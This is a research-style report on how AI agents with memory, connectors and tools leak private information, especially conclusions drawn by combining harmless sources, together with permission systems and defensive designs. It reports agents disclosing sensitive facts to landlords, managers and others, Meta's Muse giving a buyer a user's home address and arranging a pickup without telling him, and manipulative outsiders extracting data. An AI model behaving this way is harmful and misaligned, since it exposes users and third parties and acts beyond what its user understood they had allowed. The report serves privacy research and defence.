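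### What an assistant remembers

An assistant with persistent memory can disclose something months after the user mentioned it. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) created ten fictional people, each with about 147 remembered facts, such as an income, an illness or a divorce. Models then wrote messages for each person in about 46 situations, for example to a landlord or a doctor. A fact that is necessary in one message may be inappropriate in another. To label the facts for each situation, the researchers had GPT-5 play three people with different attitudes to privacy, and they kept only the labels on which all three agreed. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, so it may have had some advantage.

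The mistakes are obvious. The models gave a benefits coordinator a divorce case number, told a landlord about a suspended nursing license, and told an emergency room about a withheld bonus.

The researchers count a fact as leaked if a model reveals it even once where it does not belong, across all the situations and five attempts at each. By this measure, GPT-5 leaked 25.1% of the facts and Qwen3-32B leaked 69.1%. GPT-4o leaked the least, 14.8%, but it included only 43.9% of the facts that its messages needed, compared with 56.6% for GPT-5.

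With one attempt at each message, GPT-5's rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. The rate can rise this way without the model becoming more careless, since a fact with a 1% chance of slipping out in each task has a 33% chance of slipping out at least once in 40 tasks. The cumulative figure matters more to someone who uses an assistant every day, because later messages can't undo what one bad message revealed to the landlord.

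*CIMemories* tests models on facts already in memory, so a model can fail without combining anything. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds the step of combining facts. In its example, a user mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. In a later session, a public directory shows that the code stands for a counseling program at a particular clinic. An agent can infer that the user is going to counseling on that date only by combining all three sessions. The user might later ask for something as ordinary as a packing list.

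The team wrote 288 such cases and used them to test six memory systems with the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B. The model disclosed the full conclusion in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, and in 22.9% when it could read the full text of every earlier conversation. A memory system that loses a piece or fails to find it unintentionally protects the user.

These rates are far below the 88.6% on TOP-Bench, mostly because of how the researchers set up and scored the test. A case counts as a leak only if the answer connects the person to the service, the place and the date in at least two of three attempts, so an answer that mentions the counseling but not the date does not count. The researchers also told the model not to volunteer private facts, and it completed only 13.5% to 20.1% of the tasks. The two studies therefore do not contradict each other, but anyone who quotes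 a leakage rate should say what counted as a leak.

Yang and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that combining records causes the disclosure. They replaced the names and codes that linked one record to another, and looked at 207 cases in which the service, place and date all remained visible. The model could still read every sensitive detail in these cases but had lost much of what connected them. Disclosure fell from 25.6% to 8.7% when the model had the complete history, and from 15.0% to 1.9% when it used a memory system called MemGPT.

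### Instructions or training?

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to protect privacy. Qiao and colleagues tried three such instructions. One told the model to share only what the task needs, another only what suits the recipient and purpose, and the third only what privacy law and policy allow. When the models answered without reasoning, none of the instructions brought average leakage across four models below 86%.

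They also trained Qwen3-32B using a method called TOP-Align. The model first learned from 1,500 answers that complete a task safely, then from 1,800 pairs of answers, one safe and one flawed. Most of the flawed answers leaked the conclusion or gave needless private details, and 386 were refusals of tasks that the model could have done safely. Without these examples, a model can learn that refusing is the safest answer. The researchers tested the trained model on 500 new tasks. The original Qwen3-32B leaked less on these tasks than on TOP-Bench.

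The table compares this training with the most effective of the three instructions, and does the same for the web searches of Gurung and colleagues.

| Test and model | Remedy | Leakage | Tasks or chains completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool tasks, Qwen3-32B | None | 78.4% | 98.8% |
| | Instruction | 74.0% | 97.8% |
| | Training | 64.8% | 97.4% |
| Web searches, Qwen3-4B | None | 34.0% | 48.7% |
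| | Instruction | 25.5% | 44.5% |
| | Training | 6.5% | 58.1% |
| | Training and instruction | 5.1% | 57.4% |

Training worked better than instructions in both studies, but the gap was much wider for web searches. An agent can often find the same web page with a vaguer query, whereas an answer in the tool tasks has to discuss the records that contain the fragments. The training methods also differ. Gurung and colleagues penalized the agent for its own leaking queries, while TOP-Align uses a fixed set of examples. Neither team tried the other's method, so it is hard to say which difference matters more.

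Training is not always the stronger remedy, though. On TOP-Bench, reasoning together with the instruction to include only what the task needs lowered the average leakage of four models from 89.4% to 69.8%, a drop of almost 20 points, compared with 14 for TOP-Align. The models and tasks were different, and Qiao and colleagues tested TOP-Align only with reasoning off, so a model with both might leak even less.

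The effect of an instruction also varies widely between models. In the web search tests, the instruction cut Gemma4-31B's leakage from 9.7% to 1.9% but left StepFun-3.5-Flash's at about 40%. It lowered GPT-OSS-20B's leakage from 42.9% to 34.8% and raised the share of chains solved. The instruction mainly made the agents search less, not more carefully. In the tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues, stricter instructions made GPT-5 leave out necessary facts along with inappropriate ones. A company therefore can't assume that an instruction will still work after it switches models.

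Other training results are encouraging but incomplete. Schneier (2026), in *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*, describes a study in which researchers used only 700 synthetic examples to teach models to reason about which information is appropriate in a given situation. The improvement carried over to a separate privacy test. When Yang and colleagues tested a model trained this way on their own cases, it disclosed less than the original model but still disclosed some information, and it completed fewer of the tasks that depended on what the memories contained.

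### How often would this happen?

None of these studies estimates how common such disclosures are in daily life. To do that, researchers would need to know what share of real tasks contain a hidden sensitive conclusion. Suppose an assistant does 1,000 tasks a year for one user and discloses 80% of the sensitive conclusions it could draw. The user can expect a little less than one disclosure a year if one task in 1,000 contains such a conclusion, but 40 if one task in 20 does. The benchmarks help to estimate the disclosure rate but not the share of real tasks that contain a sensitive conclusion, because their designers put one in every task.

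Real assistants also combine the channels that researchers test separately. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) found that every benchmark it examined covers only one of the places where an agent handles data, such as its tools or its memory. An assistant with a mailbox, a memory and web search could leak through all three, and adding up the leak rates measured for each channel would not give the total.

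The tests may also miss some leaks. Most check whether the agent states or clearly implies a conclusion, but a reader can sometimes work it out from details the agent includes. For example, if the assistant that claims the taxi fares writes that it has excluded "four private Tuesday morning trips", a colleague who knows about the Tuesday absences may guess that the trips were to a clinic, even though the assistant never mentioned one. *InferPriv* (2026) examines this kind of leak by testing whether the recipients of an assistant's everyday messages can infer things it never stated.

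### When the only reader is the user

TOP-Bench gives its leakage judge the sensitive conclusion and the agent's answer, but not who will read the answer. Telling the employee "You may be planning to leave for Competitor Corp" therefore counts the same as telling the manager. Under contextual integrity, only the disclosure to the manager would usually be a breach. Mireshghallah and colleagues avoid the problem by naming an outside recipient for every message.

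There are still some reasons to count disclosures to the user. People forward an assistant's answers without reading them closely, so a note written for the user can soon reach other people. A conclusion can also cause harm if it stays in the assistant's memory or is unwelcome news to the user.

But counting them in full can cause a problem once developers use the score to train models. TOP-Align teaches a model not to state the conclusion, whoever is reading. A model that learned this too well might not warn its user that a draft report hints at a job search, or that two prescriptions are dangerous together. It would be better to report separate rates for conclusions that reach other people and conclusions that only the user sees, and to penalize a model mainly for the first. Both the judge and the agent would need to know who receives each answer.

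## Do today's permission systems notice combination?

Training and instructions are meant to change what a model discloses. Permission systems instead limit which accounts an agent can open and which actions it can take. These limits are enforced outside the model, so they can protect people even when the model behaves badly. But the assistant in the expense-report example had permission to read all four of its sources, so a current product would protect people in that case only if one of its checks responded to the four together.

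### How an agent gets access

An agent usually gets into an account through OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access without giving it the password. When the employee connects a calendar, the calendar company shows a consent screen listing the scopes, or permissions, the assistant is requesting, such as reading events. If the employee agrees, the company issues a token, which the assistant sends with each later request. Anthropic calls these connections connectors, and most of them use OAuth 2.0. Most of Anthropic's own connectors for Google, Microsoft and Slack can read data but not change it.

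Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic created. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) found that 16 of 22 large technology and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, use MCP in their own products. The July 2026 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires the authorization servers that issue tokens to use OAuth 2.1, a newer version of the OAuth standard. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, compares the authorization server to a passport office and the MCP server in front of each tool to a bouncer, who checks every token against a local policy. The calendar's MCP server cannot see what the bank's MCP server has allowed.

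Scopes can be broader than a task needs. If a server doesn't specify which scopes are needed, a general-purpose agent program requests every scope the server advertises, because it can't determine which are necessary. The November 2025 revision of the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2025) added incremental consent, so an agent can start with a narrow scope and request others as needed. That reduces unnecessary access, but each new request still concerns one server. Authorization is also optional under the protocol, and tools that run on the user's computer take their credentials from that machine.

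After the employee connects an account, the assistant's settings determine when it has to ask before using that account. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels: always ask, read without asking, take low-risk actions without asking, and take all supported actions without asking. Users may be able to choose a different level for each connected account. When ChatGPT has to ask, it shows a card with the app and the proposed action, and the user can decline, allow it once or, in some cases, always allow it. Anthropic lets a company's administrators set each tool to Always allow, Needs approval or Blocked. Anthropic says Claude's browser extension still asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorization, even on a website where the user has chosen "always allow".

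Employers add role-based access, which ties permissions to a person's job. In Anthropic's version, an owner adds a connector for the organization and decides which groups get it. Each member then connects an account. Claude inherits that member's permissions, so it can't open a file the member can't open.

### The expense report, call by call

Suppose the employee's assistant follows ChatGPT's rules, and the employee has let it read without asking but not make changes without asking. The expense report then takes five calls:

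| Call | Check | What the agent reads or sends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read bank transactions | Read scope granted | A restaurant charge | Pass |
| Read calendar | Read scope granted | Lunch with Jason M. | Pass |
| Read contacts | Read scope granted | Jason M. is a recruiter at Competitor Corp | Pass |
| Read search history | Read scope granted | A search for "non-compete validity" | Pass |
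| Email the report to the manager | Send scope granted, employee approves | The expenses and a sentence about a possible job search | Pass |

Every permission check worked as intended. The tokens were valid, the employee had agreed to each scope, and role-based access control would not have changed the outcome because employees are entitled to read their own calendars.

A stricter setting, "always ask", would help a little. The employee would see a prompt before each of the four reads and might wonder why an expense report needs the search history. But each prompt would appear before the tool returned anything, so the employee would have to predict what the four results would reveal together. In the taxi case, even a careful employee would approve every read because the task needs them all.

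The email is the best chance to catch the problem, because the conclusion is in writing by then. OpenAI gives sharing sensitive personal information as an example of an action that may need additional review, so ChatGPT might refuse to send the report or give a warning. But it might also treat a guess about a job search as ordinary office news, and then the disclosure depends on whether the employee reads the whole draft before pressing Allow.

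### Why checking each return is not enough

The same problem arises with any rule that judges tool returns one at a time, however good it is at recognizing secrets. Using the earlier notation, where I is the instruction, o is a tool return and ⊢ means "supports with high confidence", the argument is:

1. The rule judges each return separately, and admits o whenever (I, {o}) supports no sensitive conclusion.
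2. In a mosaic inference, some set M of two or more returns supports a sensitive conclusion S, though no single return does.
3. Suppose the returns in M also support no other sensitive conclusion by themselves. Then the rule admits all of them.
4. The agent now has the whole of M, and (I, M) ⊢ S.

The assumption in step 3 is necessary because a return may be sensitive for an unrelated reason. If the bank statement also showed a payment to a debt collector, the rule might block it and prevent a mosaic inference by luck. Apart from such cases, the rule lets every mosaic inference through. A better detector would not help, because the argument already assumes a perfect one.

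A rule that checks the output of each tool call separately can therefore prevent such an inference only by blocking output that is harmless by itself. The clinic with the color cards could keep an agent from learning a diagnosis by never letting it read a card, but then the agent could never tell patients their own results.

The argument shows only that the agent will have enough information to draw the conclusion, not that it will draw it or tell anyone. It also does not rule out at least three other kinds of rule, and current products include limited forms of two of them.

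A rule can depend on what the agent has already read. The privacy penalty that Gurung and colleagues used in training did this with web searches. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, some connected sources restrict web searches, which can prevent leaks through queries. Some sensitive sources can also stop ChatGPT from saving new memories, which can keep a conclusion from outlasting the conversation. But as OpenAI describes them, these restrictions are triggered by a single source, whatever else the agent has read, so neither applies if no single source in the expense report counts as sensitive.

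A rule can also let the agent read freely but check what it sends and to whom. Anthropic says that when Claude works in a shared workplace channel using someone's personal connectors, that person can review every result before it appears, or only the results that a sensitive-content check flags. Such a check could catch the sentence about the job search, however many sources the agent combined to produce it. It would be less likely to catch a remark about "four private Tuesday morning trips", which doesn't mention illness but from which an informed colleague could infer a lot.

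Finally, a rule can depend on purpose and block whatever the task doesn't need. The assistant then couldn't open the search history while writing an expense report, even though the search proves nothing by itself. This rule escapes the argument because it deliberately blocks harmless results. It works well when the task doesn't need those results, but it can't help with the taxi fares, because the expense report needs them.

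### What should a rule count together?

A rule that depends on history has to define history, which raises the same grouping question that Kerr raised about police surveillance. Suppose a company decides that no task may read both the contact list and the search history. On Monday an employee asks the assistant who was at last week's lunches, and it reads the calendar and the contact list. On Tuesday the employee asks for help finding an article from last week, and it reads the search history.

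If the rule applies to each session separately, both tasks comply. That is the right result if the assistant keeps nothing from Monday, because nobody ever has both pieces, as with the two police agencies that never share their files. But if the assistant saved a note on Monday that the employee had lunch with a competitor's recruiter, it may retrieve that note on Tuesday. The rule would still let the task continue, because the task would use a memory and a search history, neither of which is the contact list.

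A better unit is probably everything that can reach the same context window, including memory. The company would then have to record where each memory came from and apply the contact list's restrictions to notes based on that list. Permissions don't normally last as long as the notes do. Disconnecting an app from ChatGPT doesn't delete old chats, saved files or memories, and OpenAI advises users to review every place where the information appears. *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, by the campaign group Privacy International, warns that agents may "generate new datasets on you".

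Sub-agents cause a similar problem within one task. An agent could have one sub-agent summarize the week's lunches and another summarize recent searches. Each sub-agent would comply with the company's rule, and the main agent would receive both summaries without opening either source. If the rule counted only direct reads, a programmer could evade it by adding a sub-agent, much as the police could evade a five-day limit by adding an agency.

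When several providers are involved, there may be nobody who can keep count. Kochar and colleagues describe an agent that reads a user's calendar and asks another company's travel agent to book a trip. The travel agent then passes the user's name and dates to a hotel's agent. The user typically knows about only the first agent. A rule enforced by the calendar company would not cover information the hotel's agent already had. The Agentic AI Foundation says that agents can also go on working across several systems long after the user's first request.

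Combination is even harder to notice when a company has several users. Anthropic keeps people's connectors separate in a shared channel, so a colleague's request can't make Claude search the employee's mailbox. But once Claude posts a result, everyone in the channel can read it. The employee might post a lunch schedule, a colleague might post a list of recruiters, and a manager's assistant could combine them without using anyone else's account.

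Software has one advantage over the courts here because an agent platform can record every call and check the record before making another, whereas one police agency may not know what another has collected. Some companies already have much of this information. OpenAI says that authorized administrators on eligible workplace plans can see records of the requests ChatGPT sent to apps and related response information.

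But a complete record of what an agent has read is also a detailed file on the user. Kochar and colleagues point out that a log containing full requests can preserve a conversation after the application has deleted it, and that even a log containing only decisions shows what someone's agent has been doing. A company that tracks more of what agents read to prevent mosaics has to keep more of the pieces in one place, or at least keep a list of where they are.

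### What audits of products have found

Kochar and colleagues have made the broadest survey of the controls users get. They started with the ten largest technology companies and the ten most valuable AI companies, then added xAI and DeepSeek because their chatbots are so widely used. Four of the 22 had no suitable public product, which left 30 products from 18 companies. In October 2026 they collected each product's privacy policies, help pages and developer documentation, using Claude Opus 5.5 to find pages and checking every page by hand. They found 788 settings and actions, which they sorted into 32 types with the model's help.

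The types that bear most directly on combining information are below. The totals vary because some controls don't apply to every product.

| Control | Products that offer it |
|---|---|
| Limit which apps, sites, files and networks an agent can reach | 21 of 28 |
| Require approval before the agent acts | 19 of 28 |
| Turn off or limit memory | 18 of 28 |
| Choose which connectors and third parties receive data | 18 of 30 |
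| Turn off personalization based on other data | 11 of 28 |
| Revoke an agent's access and clear its working state | 11 of 28 |
| Filter or mask sensitive data | 7 of 30 |
| Opt out of human review | 6 of 30 |

None of the named types lets a user allow an agent to use two sources separately but not together. Turning off personalization based on other data comes closest, since it can stop one product from using another service's records to shape what it does. But that setting covers personalization, and the sentence about the job search was not an attempt to personalize anything.

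Having more settings also doesn't mean people can use them easily. Kochar and colleagues found 49 controls in Microsoft's Copilot app, 48 in ChatGPT, 31 in Meta AI and 27 in Google's Gemini app, but across all the products, only 40% of the settings and actions had a documented default. Someone who never opens the menus often can't tell what they have agreed to. A private mode may also keep more than its name suggests. Google keeps Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours, and Anthropic keeps Claude's incognito chats for 30 days.

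The audit covers what companies documented, not whether the controls work. The researchers viewed everything from the United States and may have missed settings that appear only after a login, under a business contract or in Europe.

They also built eight small demonstration systems to test the controls they want. In one, a user runs eight ordinary searches, on subjects such as food benefits and the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug. A classifier uses the searches to infer the user's health, finances, housing and job status, then writes a profile. When the user opts out of inference, the system doesn't write the profile but still makes the inferences. The metformin search suggests diabetes by itself, so this isn't quite a test of mosaics, but it exposes a weakness in any opt-out that works by controlling storage. The researchers recommend preventing the classifier from running, and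 acknowledge that this is harder with a general-purpose model, which may draw unrelated conclusions while answering a question.

In another demonstration, on leakage through queries, an agent researches a phone by querying eight technology publishers and sends the user's preference against logging with each query. The publishers that honor it stop keeping records. The AI provider can see more of the queries together than any other party, but its log of which publishers the agent consulted, in what order and with what questions, hardly changes.

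*AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) monitors what agents do, whereas Kochar and colleagues read documentation. It has several language models read an agent's privacy policy and vote on what it means. This produces a list of data types, each with the conditions for collecting it, the purposes for using it, the third parties who may receive it and how long the company may keep it. While the agent runs, a program on the user's computer looks for sensitive data in what the agent receives and sends. AudAgent compares each use with the list and can warn the user or block the operation.

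RIT's *New privacy tool helps detect when AI agents become double agents* reports that researchers found many policies with no explicit protection for Social Security numbers. Agents built on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models did not refuse to process the numbers through outside tools, while agents built on GPT-4o consistently refused. These are older models, so the comparison may no longer hold. The researchers also consider policy terms such as "personal information" too vague for meaningful compliance checks, and that criticism is likely to stay relevant longer.

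AudAgent is useful against direct leaks, because a Social Security number has a recognizable format and rarely belongs in a restaurant booking. It would help much less with the expense report. Zheng and colleagues define compliance for one data item at a time, by whether the policy permits the agent's use of that item. If a policy allows the agent to process calendar entries, contacts and searches, AudAgent would correctly report that an agent using all three had followed it.

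### An address on Facebook Marketplace

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's new agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Grantham-Philips (2026) reports in the Associated Press article *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* that Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup without telling Robb. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse messaged "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb was not there.

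This was a direct disclosure, not a mosaic, because Muse passed on a single fact, the address Robb had given it as a pickup location. The case shows that a user's consent may settle little even when no facts are combined.

Robb had chosen to always allow Marketplace messages. He thought Muse would answer questions but check with him before accepting an offer or sharing his address. He later learned that the permission also covered a reply template containing the address, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). Muse has separate checks for steps such as sending email and making purchases, but inviting a stranger to someone's home counted as a Marketplace reply. A Meta executive said the company's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb said Meta planned to make the prompt clearer.

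Meta's statement may well be accurate, which is a problem for relying on consent. Robb knew that Muse had his address and that buyers would write to him, and he still misjudged what he had allowed. It is harder for someone who connects a mailbox, a calendar and a contact list to judge what they are allowing, because the conclusion they might want to keep private hasn't been drawn yet. Robb could have learned from a clearer prompt that Muse might share his address, but nobody could warn the employee that the assistant might guess at a job search without first working out what the four sources revealed.

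Muse also made an error unrelated to permissions when it seemed to suggest that Robb would take $100 less than his minimum for another item, which Meta acknowledged was a mistake. Users and companies disagree about whether the permissions are always enforced. The columnist Jason Aten reported that Muse had watched notifications on his Mac, including private messages, even though he had not granted it the required access. Meta replied that the feature is opt-in and requires two separate settings. In October Apple announced new Mac controls on agents' access to mail, messages and browsing history, without naming any company.

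A user's consent also doesn't protect the people they exchange messages with. Veronica Rivera, a privacy researcher at Georgia Tech, told Grantham-Philips that an agent reading someone's inbox also reads what friends and family sent, "even if they never explicitly agreed to that".

### What permissions do well

Permissions for individual sources are easy to understand. Anyone can predict roughly what will happen if they block the calendar. Permissions for combinations would be far harder to manage, because n sources can form 2ⁿ − n − 1 combinations of two or more. The employee's four sources form 11, and ten sources would form 1,013. Few people would answer a thousand questions about which accounts may be combined, and Kochar and colleagues worry that too many controls would become like cookie banners, which people click through without reading.

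People can also take permissions back. Disconnecting one of Claude's connectors removes its access immediately, according to Anthropic. This protects whatever arrives in the account afterward, such as next month's bank statement, but not what the agent has already read. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to a credit card can take in all the card's past transactions within seconds, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen.

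Permissions probably stop most direct leaks too, at least when people set them narrowly. To leak a fact, an agent must be able to read it and send it somewhere, and a user can block either step. An assistant that can't send messages can't email a diagnosis to a manager, however badly its model behaves. Robb's case shows why a narrow setting is safer than a broad one with a reassuring name, but neither audit measured how many leaks permissions prevent in practice.

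Narrow permissions give some protection against mosaics, because an agent can't combine data it can't read. If the employee disconnects the search history, the number of possible combinations falls from 11 to four, and the lunch alone is much weaker evidence of job hunting than the lunch and the search together. The agent can complete the expense report without the search history, but an employee claiming taxi fares can't withhold the taxi records in the same way, because the claim depends on them.

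## Which designs could limit what an agent pieces together?

Permissions for single sources can't stop an agent from combining individually harmless facts, so researchers have looked for ways to intervene before the agent reads anything, between reads, when it sends a message, and after the task is over. Several recent designs borrow solutions from governments and banks, which have long had the same problem with human readers.

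### Access limited to the task

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) splits an assistant into two language models. The first, the minimizer, sees the user's task and all the user's data, and selects what the task needs. The second talks to the outsider and sees only that selection. The outsider's messages never reach the minimizer, so someone who invents an emergency can at most trick the second model into revealing what the minimizer selected. If the outsider has a good reason to want more, the assistant can ask the user.

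The researchers tested this on invented people, with facts such as age, medications and favorite food. With Google's Gemini Ultra, an ordinary assistant held back 94% of the facts it should have held back, but only 45% when the outsider's question was manipulative. AirGapAgent held back 97% in both cases, but it also shared fewer of the facts the task needed, 89% compared with 99% for the ordinary assistant. With GPT-4, that gap was less than one percentage point.

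In the expense-report example, a minimizer would probably release the restaurant charge and the calendar entry but not the search history. In the earlier calculation, leaving out the search history lowers the estimated chance that the employee is looking for a job from 84% to 34%.

AirGapAgent's minimizer judges each fact separately, though, and doesn't consider what the released facts reveal together. In tests with manipulative questions, the minimizer withheld the person's gender 73% of the time, but the assistant kept it hidden in only 39% of open-ended answers. The researchers note that a model can guess gender from other data, such as an email address. The design also needs a precise task. When the minimizer knew only the general area, such as recommendations, rather than the specific request, the share of private facts it withheld fell from 97% to 69%. Kochar and colleagues list this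 among the main obstacles to limiting agents' data, because it is hard to tell exactly which data a request in ordinary language requires.

Later systems apply the idea to tool calls. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes PAuth, which uses the user's request to determine which calls each service should expect. In its developers' tests, PAuth completed every harmless task and raised a warning about every attack that tried to add other calls. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Conseca, which writes a policy for the task in advance and checks each call against it. None of these systems would help much in the taxi fare example, which requires every source.

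### Walls between sources

A financial analyst who has seen one oil company's confidential plans must not advise its competitor. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned this practice into a rule for computers. The rule groups the files of competing companies into a conflict class. An analyst may open any company's files first, but doing so blocks access to the files of every other company in the class. Files in other classes remain available, so the analyst can still advise a bank.

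For the expense report, an employer could put the contact list and the search history in one conflict class. Once the assistant had looked up Jason M. in the contact list, it could not open the search history. But the assistant chooses the order of its calls, so if it opened the search history first, it would lose access to the contact list and might be unable to finish the report. A human analyst can plan which client to take on, but an agent may not know in advance which data it will need.

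Brewer and Nash also dealt with two ways around the wall. An analyst could open the second file with a different program, so the wall applies to the person, whichever program they use. An agent's wall would likewise have to cover its sub-agents and memory. An analyst could also copy an oil company's secrets into a bank's file, where a colleague who advises a competing oil company could read them. Brewer and Nash therefore forbid people to write to one company's file while they can read another company's secrets. The equivalent for an agent is a limit on what it may save to notes that other tasks can read.

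The rule is stricter than it needs to be to prevent a mosaic. If three sources reveal a secret together but no two of them do, it is enough to keep the agent away from the third, but a conflict class would let it read only one. Brewer and Nash prove that a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest conflict class. By the same reasoning, three sources in one class need three agents, and none of those agents could write a report that draws on all three sources.

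### Labels that travel with data

Another approach lets the agent read and combine but keeps track of where everything came from. In information-flow control, the system labels each piece of data and gives anything derived from it a label at least as strict. With simple levels such as low and high, the rule is

label(result) = max(label₁, label₂, …, labelₖ).

Giving a conclusion the highest sensitivity rating among its pieces works well if at least one piece is rated high. FlowSeal, which Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) describe in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, requires permission for every protected record behind a summary before the summary can go to an outsider. If the manager has no permission to see the search history, anything based on it stays out of the report. But if every piece is rated low, the conclusion is too, and the system will treat it as harmless. In the taxi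 case, the finance department might be entitled to see each receipt, calendar entry and client address.

One fix is to write a rule for a particular combination of data. *Multilateral Security*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes the system that Saudi Arabia used to manage the Haj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca. That system classified data on pilgrims' visas and data on government guests as Confidential separately, but as Secret when combined.

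Such rules work best for links between different kinds of facts. In *NCSC Technical Report*, written for the U.S. National Computer Security Center, Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues give the example of an employee's name and a salary figure, which may each be unclassified while the link between them is sensitive. A database designer can label the link. Ashby and colleagues thought that effective mechanisms for large collections of one kind of record still needed research. The 28 days of GPS readings in *Maynard* would be a collection of this kind.

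To apply a rule about a combination, the system has to record which sources went into each result. It can do this by attaching a label that lists them, such as {contacts, search history}. But the number of different labels grows quickly. According to *Multilateral Security*, some intelligence agencies have more than a million active combinations of codewords, and managing them is a significant problem.

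Agents make it worse because a language model's output may depend on anything in its context window. A cautious system would label the total on the expense report with every source the assistant had opened, and might then refuse to send it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. When every item carries every label, the labels no longer distinguish one item from another. *GIF* (2026) accepts that some influence is unavoidable and measures how much information flows from each input, rather than requiring that none does. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs affected a tool call and drops the other labels. Its method removed more unnecessary labels than any of the seven methods it was compared with, significantly more than six of them, and kept nearly all the labels needed to detect attacks.

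Mosaics may be a harder test than attacks, because each piece of a mosaic can have a weak influence. A system that drops labels for weak influence could drop the labels on the pieces that form the mosaic.

### What could the recipient work out?

Staab and colleagues designed PrivacyFlow to check what each recipient could infer before the agent acts. A planning model divides the task into steps and lists the information the agent would send, including its source, whom it concerns and why it was collected. The model also profiles what each recipient probably knows already. Another model then combines the planned message with that profile and looks for new sensitive conclusions the recipient could draw. It adds these to the list as if the agent had planned to send them. The system then approves, revises or blocks the plan, or asks the user.

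In the researchers' example, a meeting agenda mentioned departures from procedure and remedial actions. The manager under review could have inferred from it that there was a confidential audit, which the agenda did not mention. For the expense report, PrivacyFlow could detect that a manager who knows Competitor Corp might take the lunch as a sign of a job search. It could also catch the remark about "four private Tuesday morning trips" if the recipient's profile included the Tuesday absences.

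The team tested six models on 986 invented sequences of about six tasks each, with email, a calendar and notes. PrivacyFlow cut the number of tasks with a privacy failure by 53% to 80%. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share of tasks without a failure rose from 89.5% to 95.0%, and the share of sequences without one rose from 52.9% to 75.1%. The share is lower for sequences because a sequence counts as a failure if any of its tasks fails. If failures were independent, a 95% success rate per task would leave about 74% of six-task sequences (0.95⁶) without a failure, so someone who uses an assistant every day would still see failures regularly.

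PrivacyFlow reduced task completion more for some models than for others. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 3.8 Flash's average score fell only from 0.97 to 0.94, but DeepSeek V3.2's fell from 0.90 to 0.72. Much of this loss may be avoidable. Of the 240 tasks that Gemini failed only with PrivacyFlow, 201 involved no privacy failure with or without it, and most of those 201 went wrong because the agent left out details the task required. PrivacyFlow also made tasks take about four times as long and use about three times as much text.

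Some models protected privacy largely by consulting the user. GPT-5.4 did so in 89% of tasks, which few people would tolerate, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 3%. In these tests, another model played the user and approved most requests.

These results cover every kind of disclosure, and the most common cause among ordinary agents was oversharing, so they don't measure how well PrivacyFlow prevents mosaics in particular. The approved list is also only guidance, so the model that carries out the plan can still open the mailbox and depart from what the planner allowed.

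### Refusing a question because of earlier answers

Statistical databases have long had a version of this problem. Suppose a payroll database gives totals but never an individual's salary. The total for a team of ten is $700,000, and the total for everyone on the team except Ana is $620,000. Each answer covers at least nine people, but subtracting one from the other shows Ana earns $80,000. A database with inference control would answer the first query but refuse the second, because the two answers together would reveal her salary.

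For an agent, inference control would repair the weakness in checking each tool return separately. Let H be everything the agent has already read. The system admits a new return o only if

(I, H ∪ {o}) ⊬ S for every sensitive conclusion S.

In the expense-report example, the bank statement, calendar and contact list would pass, and the search history would not.

But a refusal can also reveal information. Suppose the database also reports the highest salary in any group, and the highest among Ana, Ben and Carla is $90,000. Someone then asks for the highest between Ana and Ben. If that is also $90,000, the database can safely answer. If it is lower, the answer would show that Carla earns $90,000, so the database refuses. Anyone who knows the rule can learn Carla's salary from the refusal.

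A database can leak information by rejecting an entry. The lecture slides *Multilevel Security (MLS)* (2021) describe a user without clearance who tries to add a record for Ann. If the database rejects it because a secret record already exists, the user learns something about Ann. One remedy is to keep two versions of the record, one for each level of clearance.

If the system closes the search history only when it contains something incriminating, an agent that knows about the lunch could draw a similar conclusion from finding it closed. The system can avoid this by deciding whether to close the history without looking at its contents. A Chinese wall does this by closing the search history once the agent has opened the contact list, whatever the employee searched for. However, it also closes many harmless search histories.

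Exact checking can also take too long. Suppose a clinic's database records whether each of 30 patients has a condition and reports how many people in a chosen group have it. To be sure that the answers so far don't reveal anyone's diagnosis, a checker may have to consider about a billion (2³⁰) possible databases. Shortcuts exist for many cases, but the general problem is coNP-hard, so no known method is fast for all of them. Mailboxes and calendars don't have a complete list of conclusions to check, so a language model has to judge what the evidence supports.

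### A budget for privacy loss

Instead of predicting each conclusion, a system could limit the total that it gives away. Differential privacy does this for statistics by adding random noise to each answer. It requires that for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set of possible outputs R,

Pr[output in R | D] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output in R | D′].

A small ε (epsilon) means the answer looks almost the same whatever a person's record contains. Under the basic composition rule, the privacy losses from several answers add up, so 20 calls with an ε of 0.5 each have a total ε of 10.

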